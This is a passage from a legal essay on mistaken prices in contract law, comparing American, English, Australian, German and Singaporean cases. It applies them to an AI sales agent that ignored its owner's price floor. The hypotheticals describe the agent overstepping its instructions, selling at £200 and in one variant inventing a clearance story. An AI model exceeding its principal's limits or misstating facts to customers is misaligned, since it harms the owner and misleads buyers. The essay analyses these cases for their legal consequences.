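All of this assumes that a model's output can count as agreement. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that it can't when it doesn't reflect anyone's intentions. He is arguing against a strict version of the objective theory, which holds that outward signs of agreement are enough. Some scholars accept that version. One is Linarelli, who holds that contract law requires only outward appearances, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

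Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* illustrates Toomey's argument with an exchange between two language models. One offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the other replies that it has a deal. A bystander would think they had agreed, so on the strict theory they have made a contract. Toomey considers this absurd because he thinks words communicate only if somebody intends them to. Clouds that happened to spell out a sentence would communicate nothing. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, also concern beings with minds.

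Toomey therefore prefers the late Larry Solan's view that the objective theory is a rule about evidence. Courts want to enforce what people actually agreed to, but they distrust what someone says about their intentions once that person wants to get out of a deal. On this reading, Zehmer's real intentions mattered, but he lost because his story about joking was easy to invent.

Hoffman, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, largely accepts the theory but doubts that it will settle real disputes. A dispute over messages exchanged by two models with nobody behind them is unlikely to reach court. Toomey allows for people who agree in advance to be bound by a program's output, as some traders do. Hoffman replies that the coming disputes will mostly fall between these examples, where a person authorised the software but not the particular deal. For those cases, he points out that nearly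 every American state has a statute under which software can make contracts for its owner without anyone reviewing the terms. He adds that a supplier who has already shipped the goods has relied on the deal, and that if "my agent did it" became a complete defence, businesses would hand more over to software and disclaim more of what it did.

Hoffman also warns that an owner may later become bound by an unauthorised deal if she knowingly keeps its benefit, which lawyers call ratification. In his example, a purchasing agent makes 12,000 deals on a bad term over a weekend, and on Monday the staff keep paying the invoices. The owner of the £1,000 machine is safer because the next morning she refused to deliver it. She should return the £200 just as promptly.

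Hoffman discloses an interest in the subject. He wrote a paper on it with Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which resolves commercial disputes. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the AAA-ICDR's summary of that paper, predicts that courts will apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

Toomey's main argument has little bearing on the sale of the £1,000 machine, because a person set the agent to work and another person wanted the machine. His account of the objective theory could still help the owner. She wrote down the 10% limit before any dispute began, so it isn't the kind of after-the-fact story that Solan's rule guards against. Hoffman has a good answer in case (a), since the buyer couldn't see the limit and may have made plans that depended on the sale. His answer is weaker in case (c), where the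 buyer wrote the approval himself and can hardly claim to have relied on it. A shop that can refuse only such buyers still loses money on its agent's ordinary mistakes, so it keeps most of its reason to supervise the software.

The two positions may also apply at different stages of a lawsuit. George Cohen, in *The Objective Theory of Contract and the Role of Fault*, argues that contract law uses several kinds of objectivity. For offer and acceptance, courts mainly consider what one side showed the other, so the owner's hidden limit counts for little. For defences such as unilateral mistake, they consider all the evidence of intention except the parties' own testimony, so a written instruction from before the sale would be good evidence that she never meant to sell for £200.

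## When does the law release a seller from its own mistake?

Suppose the buyer of the £1,000 machine does have a contract for it at £200. The owner can still ask a court to release her because the price was a mistake. Lawyers call this a unilateral mistake because only one party made it. Courts are wary of the argument because buyers need to rely on the prices sellers give them. American, English, Australian and German law all release some mistaken sellers, but they differ on whether the buyer must have known of the mistake and whether a released seller must pay compensation.

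### A misprinted Jaguar

On 26 April 1997 a Californian newspaper advertised a used 1995 Jaguar at a Lexus dealership for $25,995. The dealer meant to charge $37,995. It had told the newspaper to replace that car in the advertisement with a 1994 Jaguar at $25,995, but the newspaper changed the price and left the old description. Nobody at the dealership checked the final version.

Brian Donovan had seen other 1995 Jaguars for $8,000 to $10,000 more. He test-drove this one, noticed worn tyres and what looked like rust, and offered the advertised price. The salesman told him the price was a mistake. The sales manager apologised and offered to pay for his fuel and time, but asked $37,016 for the car, and Donovan sued.

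In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), the Supreme Court of California decided that there was a contract. Advertisements are normally only invitations to make an offer, but a Californian statute requires car dealers to sell at their advertised prices, so Donovan could reasonably treat the dealer's advertisement as an offer. The court still released the dealer, by four votes to two.

It applied section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Under that section, a seller must show that it made a mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, that the mistake materially affected the exchange to its disadvantage, and that it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair) or that the buyer had reason to know of the mistake or caused it by his own fault.

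The trial judge had found that Donovan didn't know of the mistake, so the dealer won on unconscionability alone. The decision departed from the older American rule, which released a mistaken party only if the other side knew of the mistake or had caused it. In 1902 the same court had indicated that a telegraph company's garbled message could bind a seller to the wrong price unless the buyer had reason to suspect an error. Since *Donovan*, even an honest buyer in California can lose the bargain.

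The court readily found the first two requirements met. Price is a basic assumption of a sale, and the error was $12,000, or 32% of the price the dealer intended. The court cited earlier cases in which much smaller errors had been enough, including one of 6%.

The parties mainly disputed who bore the risk of the mistake. Under section 154, a party bears that risk if the contract says so, if it knew that its knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient, or if a court finds it reasonable to assign it the risk. Under section 157, a careless party loses its right to release only if it failed to act in good faith and in accordance with reasonable standards of fair dealing.

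The Lexus dealer had failed to read one proof. Its advertising manager regularly reviewed proofs, and when staff found an error they circled it in red and pinned it to a notice board. The court called the oversight a good-faith, isolated mistake. Donovan's position was much harder to defend, because when the trial judge asked him whether a buyer could sail away in a million-dollar yacht for $1,000 because a printer had dropped some zeros, he said yes.

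On unconscionability, the court pointed out that the dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would lose more than $9,000 of that, while Donovan would gain $12,000 just by paying the advertised price. The dealer later sold the car for $38,399, so the intended price was probably close to its market value. The court also relied on a 1960 case in which it had released a builder who bid $6,500 too little on a job he meant to price at $96,494. That error was about 7%, the same as the discount Colin Fraser got on a Chevrolet by posing as the manager. But a 7% error can wipe out a builder's whole profit, while a car dealer might routinely give customers that much off.

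Justice Werdegar, dissenting, objected that the dealer had never asked for rescission. It had argued throughout that no contract existed, so neither side had presented evidence or argument about unconscionability. She suspected the loss would barely have affected the dealer. The case therefore gives limited guidance on how unfair a price has to be to justify rescission.

The £1,000 machine sold for £700 less than the owner's lowest authorised price, an error of 78%. That is proportionately much larger than the error in the Jaguar case, although £700 may be trivial to the shop. The owner's main difficulty under the American rule would be section 154. She put a language model in charge of prices, and a buyer could argue that she was aware of how limited her knowledge of its behaviour was. She could answer that car dealers also know that newspapers make misprints, and the court did not treat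 that knowledge as accepting the risk.

How often the software fails should then matter a good deal. A seller that used one of the models that often went below cost in Liu and colleagues' tests could hardly call its mistake isolated. The comparison with a newspaper is much more persuasive if the seller used a model that almost never did so.

### What the buyer knew

English law gives honest buyers more protection. In Centrovincial Estates, a 1983 case, landlords wrote to their tenants proposing a rental value of £65,000 a year when they meant £126,000, and the tenants accepted. The Court of Appeal said that the landlords could not withdraw merely because of a mistake that the tenants neither knew about nor could reasonably have known about. An English court would quite possibly have ruled for Donovan in the Jaguar case.

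A buyer who knows of the mistake and accepts anyway, which lawyers call "snapping up" the offer, gets no such protection. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the sellers offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer would have paid about a third of the intended price. The trade quoted prices per skin, as the parties had in their earlier discussions. The court concluded that the buyer must have known of the mistake and that no binding contract existed.

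The leading recent case concerns a bet made in September 2019, when James Longley telephoned the bookmaker Paddy Power and asked to put £1,300 each way on a horse called Redemptive. (An each-way bet is two equal bets, one on the horse winning and one on it finishing among the first few.) The operator had to clear the stake with a trader and by mistake asked him to approve £13,000. She then told Longley that £26,000 would leave his account, and he replied, "That's it, yeah." The horse won at 16/1, and Paddy Power's system automatically credited him with £286,000. Two days later the bookmaker reduced the credit to £28,600, and Longley sued for the difference.

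In *James Robert Longley v PPB Entertainment Limited & Ors* (2022), the High Court of Justice ruled against Longley. Mrs Justice Ellenbogen held that there was no contract for the larger bet, because Paddy Power had only been confirming the bet he had asked for. Even if there had been a contract, she would have refused to enforce it, because Longley had realised at once that something was wrong. In about ten years as a customer, he had never known Paddy Power to offer him a higher stake than he requested.

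She then held that it is not enough that a buyer ought to have noticed a mistake, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. She argued that when the judge in *Hartog* wrote that the buyer must have known, he was explaining how he could tell what that buyer did know. Later English judges had mentioned constructive knowledge without examining it. A buyer who suspects a mistake and deliberately avoids finding out still counts as knowing.

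One of her reasons is hard to accept. She wrote that if the buyer was unaware of a mistake he should have noticed, this suggests the parties did agree in their own minds. But a shop that means £1,000 and a buyer who honestly thinks it means £200 don't agree in their own minds, whether or not the buyer was careless.

Her view on this point does not bind later courts, because she didn't need it to decide the case. 4 Pump Court (2022), the chambers of the barrister who won for Paddy Power, calls it the strongest judicial statement so far but says the question is unresolved. Cartwright (2009), in *Unilateral Mistake in the English Courts*, had taken the opposite view, that the established English approach covers both actual and constructive knowledge.

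The disagreement matters most in case (a), where the buyer merely persisted. If he honestly believes that his haggling worked, he can enforce the sale under the judge's rule, but not under Cartwright's if a reasonable buyer would have realised that the shop never meant to sell at £200. In practice the results differ less than this suggests, because a judge who thinks any sensible person would have noticed will be slow to believe a buyer who says he didn't.

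Australian courts require more than knowledge of the mistake. In Taylor v Johnson (1983), Mrs Johnson had agreed to sell about ten acres for $15,000, thinking the price was $15,000 an acre. The High Court of Australia set the contract aside. It held that a party who signs a written contract under a serious mistake about a fundamental term can have the contract rescinded if the other party is aware of circumstances that point to such a mistake and deliberately tries to keep the first party from discovering it.

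That test suits two people negotiating over a document but fits an automated checkout poorly, because nobody at the shop is watching the sale and the buyer has no one to hide the mistake from. A court might treat a forged instruction as a way of concealing the mistake, but the rule is harder to apply to a buyer who sees a suspicious price and buys without saying anything.

### Germany makes the seller pay

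German law can release a mistaken seller even if the buyer is innocent. Under section 119 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a person can rescind a declaration if she was mistaken about what it meant or did not want to make a declaration with that content at all. She must also show that she would not have made it if she had known the facts and considered them sensibly. Section 120 applies the same rule to a declaration that a messenger or transmitting service has garbled, which is close to what the newspaper did to the Lexus dealer.

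However, section 121 requires the seller to rescind without culpable delay once she learns of the ground for doing so. Under section 122 she must also compensate the buyer for what he lost by relying on her declaration, up to the value the contract would have had for him. She owes no compensation if he knew or should have known of the mistake.

Suppose a German shop sells the machine for €200 and rescinds the next morning. The buyer has already spent €40 hiring a van. He has also turned down the same machine elsewhere for €850 and now has to pay €950. The shop owes him his reliance loss of €140, but not the €750 that the bargain would have saved him. If he should have realised that 80% off was an error, he gets nothing.

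German law thus considers the buyer's constructive knowledge when it divides the costs, after it has released the seller. An English court has to decide the whole case on what the buyer knew. Either the buyer gets the machine for £200, or the shop owes him only a refund.

| | Mistakes that count | Must the buyer have known? | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Restatement) | Basic assumption, with a material effect | No, if enforcement would be unconscionable; otherwise he must have had reason to know or have caused it | Voidable |
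| England | A term of the contract | Yes; constructive knowledge is disputed | Void |
| Australia (Taylor v Johnson) | A fundamental term of a written contract | He must have been aware of signs of a mistake and deliberately kept it hidden | Voidable |
| Germany | Content, expression or transmission of a declaration | No | Voidable, then void from the start; the seller may owe reliance loss |

### A wrong price or a bad judgement?

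A seller who misjudges what its goods are worth is normally bound by the sale. If the shop prices its machine at £1,000 without realising that collectors pay £5,000, it has still charged the price it intended.

The English authority for this is *Smith v. Hughes*, which the Queen's Bench decided in 1871. Hughes, a racehorse trainer, bought oats after examining a sample. He wanted old oats, but these were new. The case established that a seller who silently lets a buyer deceive himself about the goods can still hold him to the contract. Hughes would not have been bound, however, if he had thought the seller was promising him old oats and the seller had known it, because they would then have disagreed about a term of the contract. The judges ordered a new trial because the jury might not have understood this distinction.

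The law can protect some unattractive behaviour. In a 2008 case that Cartwright discusses, the oil company Statoil claimed money from Louis Dreyfus for delays in unloading a cargo of gas. Statoil's analyst wrongly used 13 October instead of 24 October as the date unloading finished, and so claimed far too little. Dreyfus's staff noticed, talked it over and decided not to tell him. The parties settled for a little over $100,000. The judge held that the settlement was valid, because the date was only a fact Statoil had used in its calculation and not a term of the deal. A second agreement, for nearly $540,000, saved Statoil. Cartwright accepts that the decision follows the authorities but doubts that the law should always let people exploit mistakes they know to be fundamental.

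AI sales agents make this distinction difficult to apply. When an employee types £10 for £1,000, the seller has plainly made a mistake about the price. But the owner of the £1,000 machine typed nothing wrong. Her agent quoted £200 and the checkout charged it while she was asleep. Her mistake was arguably about her software, which she believed would keep to her limit, and that belief resembles the Statoil analyst's belief about the date. On that view, English law would not release her for mistake, even if the buyer knew that the agent was malfunctioning, and she would have to rely on another rule, such as the law of deceit.

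The better view is that the machine's owner was mistaken about the price. She had set £900 as the lowest figure and written it down, but the agent announced a different one. The Lexus dealer's newspaper did much the same. In *Kemper*, the 1951 Californian case on which *Donovan* relied, a builder had accidentally left an item of $301,769 out of a bid. The court's explanation offers a useful test: a party held to an error of judgement has to perform the agreement he intended to make, whereas a party held to a clerical error has to perform one he never intended. The machine's owner never intended any sale below £900.

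Her argument depends on the limit, though. If she had told the agent to use its judgement and clear the stock, and it had sold the machine for £200, she would have got what she asked for from a poor negotiator, like an employer who hires a soft-hearted salesman. Many real instructions will fall between a firm limit and no limit. A business might well write "Offer a reasonable discount if it will close the sale", which would leave a court guessing at the price the owner had in mind.

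Smart contracts are programs that carry out agreements automatically on a blockchain, a record shared between many computers. Most earlier writing about them dealt with programming errors. In *I, Contract*, Giancaspro (2022) considers programs that work correctly but make a decision nobody expected or wanted, such as a coffee machine that orders unfamiliar flavours because it predicts that its owner would like variety. He concludes that the law of mistake will usually not help the disappointed party. Dhanoa, in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, likewise describes the opportunity to set such contracts aside as narrow.

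Giancaspro uses "decision" to mean a choice that is, on its face, within the program's instructions. That works for ordinary code, which has definite bounds, but a language model can disregard its price limit without any part of the software breaking down. The £200 sale was outside the owner's instructions, yet no programmer could point to a faulty line of code. Giancaspro's pessimism is convincing for agents that make bad choices within their limits, but much less so for an agent that ignored a clear limit.

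The British shop's invented discount code is an easier case because the owner had apparently never authorised a discount, so he had made no decision that could have been a misjudgment. The Toronto car dealer could also have argued that its chatbot had merely mistaken one figure for another.

### Undoing the sale

A seller can get out of a mistaken contract most easily before delivery. The owner of the machine promptly tells the buyer that she won't perform, returns his £200 and keeps the machine. Prompt notice matters in America as well as in Germany. Under the California Civil Code (2007), a party may rescind a contract entered by mistake, and the dissenters in *Donovan* stressed that the party must give notice promptly after discovering the facts. The majority thought the dealer had done enough by telling Donovan about the error, refusing to sell and offering to cover his costs.

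He had turned that money down. The court originally added that he had not sued for it either, but it deleted that remark in a September 2001 correction, *Brian J. Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001). A Californian court can order a seller who gets out of a contract to compensate the buyer where justice requires. The dissenters complained that the majority had not considered doing so. If courts used that power regularly, the results could be much like Germany's, where the seller is released from the contract and the honest buyer is no worse off for having believed the price.

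If the shop has already delivered the machine, it can normally recover it by refunding the £200. If the buyer has already resold it, the American shop often cannot recover it, because its contract was only voidable, while the English shop generally still can. An English seller therefore finds it harder to get released than an American one, but has a stronger claim to the goods once released. German law treats the sale as void from the start but regards the transfer of ownership as a separate act, which a mistake about price usually does not undo. The second buyer would normally keep the machine, and the first would owe the shop its value.

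A buyer cannot return a meal or a hotel night. Courts can order him to pay for the value he received, but this may be hard on someone who would never have bought at full price. *Donovan* cites an earlier case in which a bidder was not released from a mistaken bid because the other party had reasonably relied on it and could not be restored to its original position. A guest who has already slept in a wrongly priced room has a similar argument, unless he knew that the price was wrong.

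Another possibility in England is that the contract survives at the price the seller meant. Cartwright notes that a party who knows of the other's mistake may be bound by the terms the other intended. Paddy Power in effect treated Longley this way by paying him on a £1,300 bet, although the judge did not have to decide whether that was the legal position. The intended price is hard to identify when the seller uses a haggling agent. The owner listed the machine at £1,000 and would have accepted £900, and the buyer may not have wanted it at either price.

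Academic proposals for reforming the law of mistake online have concentrated on customers' mistakes. Becher and Zarsky (2025), in *Big Mistake(s)*, argue that people who use online platforms should sometimes be able to void their contracts for mistake and seek remedies for the data, time and attention they gave up. These remedies include restitution, which returns what a person handed over, and disgorgement, which takes away the other side's gain. The proposals would not help a shop whose agent undercharged, but they bear on what counts as putting a buyer back where he started. A shop that cancels a sale and refunds £200 may still have taken an hour of the buyer's time and kept whatever he revealed in conversation.

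## How have courts decided cases of wrong prices on websites?

Courts have mostly refused to make online shops deliver at absurdly low prices. But their reasons differ, and a shop can lose a strong case by mishandling the order afterwards. The leading decision comes from Singapore. The buyers in that case discussed the price in writing while placing their orders.

### The $66 printers

On 8 January 2003, employees of Digiland International ran a training session at the offices of a related company, Digilandmall, which sold computer equipment online. They were practising with a template that could change prices on several websites at once. The template contained the product number of a real Hewlett-Packard laser printer, which sold for 3,854 Singapore dollars. At about 3.36 p.m., one employee, Samuel Teo, uploaded it to a live website instead of the test site. Three websites immediately began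 listing the printer at $66 and describing it only as "55", both dummy figures from the exercise.

Nobody at Digilandmall noticed the mistake for nearly five days. At 9.15 a.m. on 13 January a prospective customer rang to ask whether the price was right, and the company took the printer off the sites. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The company told them the next day that it would not deliver.

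Six friends sued after ordering a total of 1,606 printers between about 2 a.m. and 4.30 a.m. on 13 January. They would have paid $105,996 for goods worth $6,189,524.

The first of them, Chwee Kin Keong, heard about the printers from a friend in an online chat at 1.17 a.m. When Chwee asked why the deal was so good, the friend said he thought somebody had posted the wrong price. "Damn don't tell me they realised their error already," Chwee replied. He said he would buy as many as he could. The friend told him such printers cost $3,000 to $4,000 elsewhere. When the friend wondered what would happen if the seller didn't honour the price, Chwee suggested suing. He ordered 100 at about 2.05 a.m. An hour later he emailed 54 friends and business contacts, saying he didn't know whether the price was an error and hoped it would still be there when they looked. He wished them luck.

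The others also placed large orders. A tax accountant looked up the market price and ordered 180 printers in five orders. Another buyer ordered ten, then 150, then 300, and another 300 three minutes later. He also woke his brother, who told him to order some for him too, so he ordered 330 on his brother's behalf. A fourth member of the group, a practising lawyer, advised the accountant that a successful order would be binding and ordered 100 himself.

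In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), the Singapore High Court held that the automatic emails, headed "Successful Purchase Confirmation", were acceptances. Digilandmall pointed out that the emails also had the words "call to enquire" beside the printer's availability, but the judge, V K Rajah, decided that this concerned delivery times. The company had deliberately avoided saying that sales depended on stock, because it wanted more orders.

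Rajah nevertheless held the contracts void for mistake, calling the case one of "predatory pack hunting". The buyers claimed that they had been too busy thinking about profit to wonder whether the price was wrong. Rajah answered that nobody can work out a resale profit without first finding out what the goods are worth, and that anyone who had done so would have seen the mistake. The lawyer said he had assumed that the model was obsolete, but he could not explain what he would have done with a hundred obsolete office printers.

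The buyers had a better argument than that phrase suggests. A buyer who finds that a printer costs US$2,000 elsewhere knows that $66 is cheap, but not necessarily that it is a mistake, because traders make a living by finding sellers who charge too little and shops sometimes clear stock at a loss. The argument failed here because $66 was under 2% of the normal price, the page had no promotion symbol, and Chwee had discussed the error in writing before he rang his friends.

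### Buyers who suspect but don't know

Five of the six buyers appealed against the ruling on mistake, while Chwee challenged only the orders on legal costs. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the result but corrected the law. Rajah had thought that a contract was void even if the buyer only ought to have known of the mistake, but the appeal judges held that it is void only if he actually knew. They read *Hartog*, the hare-skins case, the same way as the English judge in Longley's betting case would 17 years later. They also did not want someone who had innocently bought the goods from the first buyer to lose them merely because that buyer had been slow to notice a mistake.

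Buyers rarely admit that they knew a price was wrong, so a court may infer actual knowledge from the circumstances and from what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have realised. The court need only conclude that the buyer was probably aware of the error. Wilful blindness also counts as actual knowledge, provided the buyer had a real reason to suspect a mistake.

The Court of Appeal then described a second route, through equity, the body of rules English courts developed to soften the strict common law. The seller must show that it made a serious mistake about a fundamental term, that the buyer had at least constructive knowledge of the mistake, and that the buyer acted with some impropriety. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake can be enough impropriety. If the seller succeeds, the contract is voidable, and the court can impose conditions and protect anyone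 who has innocently bought the goods.

Under the equitable route, a seller can get relief against a buyer who suspects a mistake and says nothing, but not against one who carelessly fails to suspect it. A buyer can't deliberately conceal a suspicion he never had, and the court said that his impropriety must rest on facts he actually knew. It also said that the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care. Because the buyer's silence about his suspicion is enough, the Singapore rule suits an automated checkout better than Australia's rule in *Taylor v Johnson* does.

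The hardest of the six cases was that of Ow Eng Hwee, who ran an internet business. He had found the same $66 price on a second website and said that this reassured him. Later that day he telephoned the seller to confirm his orders. The appeal judges had "some slight reservation" about the finding that he actually knew of the mistake, but upheld it. They added that he would have lost in equity anyway, because he suspected a mistake and should have waited until morning to ask. They regarded the phone call as evidence of his doubts. That seems harsh, because he was at least checking, but he had ordered 136 printers first and knew that the two websites were related.

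Rajah had feared that an equitable rule would bring uncertainty and more lawsuits. In *Unilateral Mistake in Contract*, a comment on Rajah's judgment, Yeo (2004) wrote that such fears were arguably exaggerated, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The court didn't think judges would find it harder to decide what is equitable than what is reasonable.

Neither court had to decide a claim by an ordinary shopper, because none of the other 778 customers, who had ordered about three printers each on average, had gone to court. Rajah suggested that somebody who buys for his own use may not be "snapping up" at all. But he also suggested that in cases of mass mistake a court might presume that buyers knew of the mistake, and require a buyer who could have checked the price on the same screen to show that he was innocent. The Court of Appeal did not take up that second suggestion, which is hard to reconcile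 with its requirement of actual knowledge.

### In Germany, the cause of the error matters

German law lets a seller rescind for certain kinds of mistake even if the buyer is innocent, so German judges have spent more time on how the wrong price came about. In the leading case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided on 26 January 2005, an employee had set the price of a notebook computer at €2,650 and entered it correctly in the seller's stock system, but software changed it to €245 when copying it to the website's database. A customer ordered the computer and received an automatic reply that the dispatch department was handling his order. A few days later the computer arrived with an invoice for €245.

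The court allowed the seller to rescind the contract even though it had already delivered the goods. The judges saw no difference between an employee who mistypes a price and software that corrupts a correctly typed one. They treated the software like a messenger who garbles a message, which section 120 of the Civil Code covers.

The timing of the error raised a technical difficulty, because a displayed price is only an invitation and the seller became bound later, when its system accepted the order. The court said that the earlier error still had effect at that point. Ackermann (2013), a Munich law professor, considers this evasive, because nobody at the company had any belief about the price when the automatic acceptance went out, so nobody was mistaken then. In his view, the court was really attributing to the company the mistake of the employee who had set the price.

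Ackermann defends the result with a principle of neutrality, under which a business that divides the work of making a contract among several people and machines should be neither better nor worse off than a trader who does everything himself. The result for the notebook seller fits this principle, because faulty software could also have corrupted a price typed by a sole trader. But Ackermann thinks a business should bear any additional risk of error that arises from the way it is organised and that it could remove by reorganising.

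An AI sales agent does not fit the notebook case well. In that case, software corrupted a price that a person had chosen, whereas the agent selling the £1,000 machine produced the £200 price itself. A 2009 decision that Ackermann also discusses may be closer. A bank had issued certificates linked to the price of gold, and an outside firm had entered a conversion ratio of 1 instead of 0.1 because its staff had confused gold with silver. The Federal Court of Justice refused to let the bank rescind, because the staff had entered the number they meant to enter and their reason for choosing it was legally irrelevant. A buyer could argue that the agent likewise "meant" £200. The owner would answer that a program has no reasons of that kind, and that it garbled her instruction not to go below £900. Ackermann's principle gives the buyer some support, since the owner could have used ordinary code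 to enforce the limit.

A seller also has to prove what went wrong. In February 2014 a German online shop listed petrol generators at €24 each plus tax, when other shops charged at least €3,300. The managing director of an insulation company ordered ten. His company had no use for them, and somebody had looked up the market price on Google from the same computer at about the same time. The shop cancelled the order the next day, blaming a "system fault".

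OLG Düsseldorf, the regional appeal court, held that the parties had made a contract, because the shop's automatic email was headed "order confirmation" and promised to process the order promptly. It also held that the shop had no right to rescind, because the shop had mentioned only a faulty entry, without explaining it. The price might just as well have come from a faulty calculation, and German law normally holds sellers to prices they have miscalculated.

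The buyer still lost, under the general duty of good faith in section 242 of the Civil Code. An appeal court in Munich had said that knowingly exploiting an obvious pricing error was enough to make a claim abusive. The Düsseldorf judges held that, for an error of calculation, the buyer must have actually recognised the mistake, and it must also have been apparent to him that the seller could not reasonably be expected to perform. A sale at under 1% of market value met both conditions, but a buyer who knowingly took advantage of a 20% pricing error might well have kept his bargain.

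An online shop lost a case in Frankfurt because it sent a customer a free gift after discovering its pricing error. According to ARAG (2024), a legal-expenses insurer, the shop had offered smartphones at €92 instead of €928, with free headphones. It corrected the price shortly after a customer ordered several phones, but still sent him the headphones. heise online's *Price error* reports that the shop later cancelled the orders and he sued. The Frankfurt appeal court ruled in 2024 that by sending the headphones the shop had accepted the whole order, including the phones. The shop knew the right price by then, so it would have had trouble arguing that it accepted by mistake. If it hadn't sent the headphones, there might have been no contract.

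Sellers in Germany also have to rescind quickly once they discover the error. According to bevh, the German online retailers' association, courts have come to treat 14 days as the outer limit. Small firms get more latitude than large ones, and in 2004 the appeal court in Hamm allowed one big online retailer no more than four days. If an AI sales agent made the same mistake with many customers, the shop would have to write to all of them in that time.

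### Disputes that never reached judgment

Many sellers honour a wrong price to protect their reputation. In January 2002 Kodak's British website offered a digital camera package for £100 instead of £329, and automatic emails confirmed the orders. Kodak at first refused to supply the cameras but backed down after customers threatened to sue. At about 30% of the intended price, the offer could have passed for a January sale, so Kodak would have found it difficult to prove that any particular customer knew the price was a mistake.

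Airlines make such mistakes often enough that the US Department of Transportation has a policy on them. Its rules forbid airlines to raise a fare after somebody has paid for it, and for a time it applied this to mistaken fares too. In May 2015 its enforcement office announced that it would no longer enforce the rule against an airline that showed the fare was a mistake and reimbursed passengers for reasonable expenses incurred in reliance on the booking, such as a hotel room they could not cancel. The office described the policy as temporary, pending a permanent rule. Its effect is close to that of section 122 of the German Civil Code, except that reimbursement does not depend on whether the passenger should have spotted the mistake.

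### What proves that a buyer knew?

The size of the price gap is usually the first piece of evidence, but it doesn't predict the outcome by itself.

| Goods | Price shown | Intended or market price | Price shown as a share | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printers, Singapore | S$66 | S$3,854 | 1.7% | Seller |
| Notebook, Germany | €245 | €2,650 | 9.2% | Seller |
| Generators, Düsseldorf | €24 | over €3,300 | under 1% | Seller |
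| Smartphones, Frankfurt | €92 | €928 | 9.9% | Buyer |

The notebook seller did not need to prove that its customer knew of the mistake, and the Frankfurt buyer won because of the headphones. The two cases that depended on the buyer's knowledge involved prices below 2% of the normal level, which are hard to explain innocently. The £1,000 machine at £200 is priced at 20% of the normal level, so a judge would want more evidence than the price before deciding that the buyer knew.

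Evidence that the buyer looked up the market price is often powerful, because it means he knew how far the website's price was below it. But it would be perverse if buyers were safest not checking. Careful shoppers also compare prices, and may do so to find out whether an offer is genuine. The search counts for more when the buyer goes ahead without finding any explanation for the difference.

A large order or a plan to resell also suggests that the buyer knew the price was a mistake. Someone who needs a printer may buy one at a surprising price without much thought, but a person who orders 760 has presumably considered why they are so cheap. A large order suggests less when it comes from a dealer who buys in bulk every week. The Singapore buyers weren't printer dealers, and none of them had ever bought anything online on that scale.

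The time of an order is weak evidence by itself that the buyer knew of a mistake, since many people shop at night. The Singapore buyers' haste counted against them because they expected the price to disappear, as Chwee's email made plain. The Court of Appeal accepted that haste alone does not establish knowledge. Customers may also hurry because a shop has advertised a sale ending at midnight.

Buyers with relevant expertise are less believable when they say they didn't know a price was wrong. Rajah stressed that all six buyers were graduates who understood business and the internet. A friend of the lawyer, also a lawyer, in Hong Kong, thought the price was a mistake as soon as she heard about it, and Rajah used her reaction to test the buyers' accounts of their own reactions.

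The buyer's best reply is that shops sometimes do sell at very low prices. The more often a shop sells at 80% off, the less reason a customer has to think such a price is a mistake. But the Düsseldorf judges reasoned that a loss leader, a product sold at a loss to attract customers, makes sense only if the shop draws attention to the price. Digilandmall marked its promotions with a letter P in a yellow circle, and the printers had no such mark.

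What buyers say afterwards can also show that they knew the price was a mistake. A television report said that two of the Singapore group "saw a great opportunity and grabbed it", and the buyers themselves put that report in evidence. Chris Bakke's post about his one-dollar Tahoe would also have hurt his case in court.

### Reading a sales chat as evidence

In the Singapore case, the most damaging messages were ones the buyers had sent to friends. A shop with an AI sales agent already has its own record of what the buyer asked for, what the agent told him and how the price fell, and that record could help either side.

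Suppose the log for the £1,000 machine shows the agent saying that it can't go below £900, then agreeing to £200 a few messages later with no explanation. The limit was hidden from the buyer in the original example, but here he has seen it, so he has a real reason to suspect that something has gone wrong. If the agent instead told him that the machine was the last of an old line and had to go by Friday, he had an innocent explanation for the low price. It doesn't matter for this purpose that the agent made the story up, as long as the buyer believed it.

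Several of the usual signs of a buyer's knowledge are weaker evidence in a negotiation. A buyer who asks for a better price twenty times, as in case (a), may simply think that the agent can lower the price, and some shops install agents to haggle. The absence of a sale banner proves little, because a shop that haggles has no reason to advertise its lowest price. Much as with apparent authority, the forgery in case (c) is strong evidence of what the buyer knew, and the lie in case (b) is weak evidence.

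A prudent buyer might ask the agent whether the price is right. Asking before ordering would improve on Ow's conduct, but a buyer who knows he is talking to a language model should give its answer limited weight, particularly if it has just agreed to everything else. Writing to the shop's staff and waiting for a reply would be far more persuasive. A customer in Zack Giacomelli's position, who thought the BMW dealer's chatbot was a person, could more reasonably rely on its answer.

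The rejection of his code was a warning to the British customer, but he disclosed the discount to the owner by typing the code into the comments. In Singapore, that disclosure would make it harder to accuse him of deliberately hiding a suspected mistake, even if the hour of flattery still counted against him.

A chat log doesn't record what the buyer looked up in another window or told his friends, and the buyers in Düsseldorf and Singapore lost because of their searches and private messages. The shop also controls the log, so it should expect to produce the whole conversation, not just the embarrassing parts. It should also keep the agent's instructions from the day of the sale. The Düsseldorf shop could show that its buyer knew the price was wrong, but not how its own mistake had happened, so it won only because of the good-faith rule.

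## Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract?

In the pricing cases so far, a person placed each order, so a court could ask what that person knew. If the buyer also uses software, the contract may form before anyone on the buyer's side sees the price. That happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case between a cryptocurrency exchange and one of its traders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still treats the case as a leading common law authority on responsibility for trading software.

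### A sale at 250 times the market price

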